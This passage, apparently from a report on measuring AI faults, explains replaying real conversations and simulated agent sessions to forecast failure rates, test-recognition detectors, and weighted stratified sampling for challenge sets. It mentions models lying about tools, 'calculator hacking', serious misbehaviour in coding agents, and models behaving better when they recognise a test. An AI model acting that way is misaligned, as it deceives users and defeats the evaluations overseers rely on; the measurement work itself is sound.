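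The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Yet according to a retrospective test, the audit step would have found the same fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The method could therefore detect the fault in one model and still badly misjudge how common it was in another.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own users' conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real product's setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software for generating replies differed from the software that served real users, and they have since fixed this.

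### Agents, test awareness and public data

Simulations are harder to run for agents, because a coding agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past results and read-only access to online services.

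They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it did so 11.6% of the time. OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

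Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. The Production Benchmarks may also be harder to recognise than exam questions because they represent cases from production, but Williams and colleagues did not include them in this experiment.

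Outside researchers can run a rougher simulation on WildChat, the public collection of chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than chance.

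Sheahan and Carroll, who included two older models, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to show whether a fault has doubled. Errors were far larger in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat still reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, although its conversations predate that model by more than a year.

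### What challenge sets find that random samples miss

A simulation doesn't need a list of hard cases, but it can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. The same failure would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

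A challenge set can focus on conversations where such a failure is likely. If a filter picks out the riskiest 0.1% of conversations and catches most of the dangerous ones, a team can replay 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million and still have a good chance of seeing the failure. The team can't use the resulting failure rate as an estimate for ordinary use until it corrects for the oversampling, as in the stratified sampling described earlier.

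Suppose a translation log contains a million messages, and a filter flags 1% of them as risky because they mention medicines or symptoms. The model mistranslates 5% of the flagged messages and 0.01% of the rest. The team draws 2,000 messages at random from each group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages in the log | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Errors in the log | 500 | 99 |
| Messages sampled | 2,000 | 2,000 |
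| Errors expected in the sample | 100 | 0.2 |
| Weight of each sampled message | 5 | 495 |

The true error rate is 599 in a million, or about 0.06%. A team that pooled its 4,000 messages without weights would expect about 100 errors and report a rate of 2.5%, more than 40 times too high. With weights, the expected estimate is correct:

(100 × 5 + 0.2 × 495) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.06%.

The 0.2 errors is an average across possible samples. About 82% of the time, the team will find no errors in the unflagged messages, and its estimate will be around 0.05%. If it finds one, that error counts as 495 and roughly doubles the estimate to 0.1%.

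If 2,000 unflagged messages contain no errors, the error rate across all unflagged traffic could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the unflagged traffic would contain nearly 1,500 errors, three times as many as the flagged messages, and the overall error rate would be about 0.2%.

The team should therefore review more unflagged messages than flagged ones if its aim is to estimate the overall rate. For the most precise estimate, the number sampled from each group should be proportional to

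share of traffic × √[error rate × (1 − error rate)].

In this example, 18% of the reviews should go to flagged messages and 82% to the rest. With this split, the team would need about 10,000 reviews to reduce the standard error to a fifth of the true rate, compared with about 42,000 from a simple random sample. For collecting failures for a challenge set, reviewing flagged messages is a much better use of the money, since they contain 500 times as many errors per message.

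Weights are valid only if the team draws at random within each group. When reviewers pick failures because they look interesting, each failure's chance of selection is unknown, so no weight can turn the set's score into a rate. The team should draw the random sample first, record the result for every message in it, and then copy the failures into the challenge set.

The same sample can test the next model, using the same messages and weights. The estimate stays unbiased even if the filter relied on the old model's mistakes, but it could become much less precise, because the new model may make its mistakes among unflagged messages, which each carry a weight of 495. If the new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as translating a live phone call, the old logs contain no requests for it, so the team has to write or collect those tests separately.
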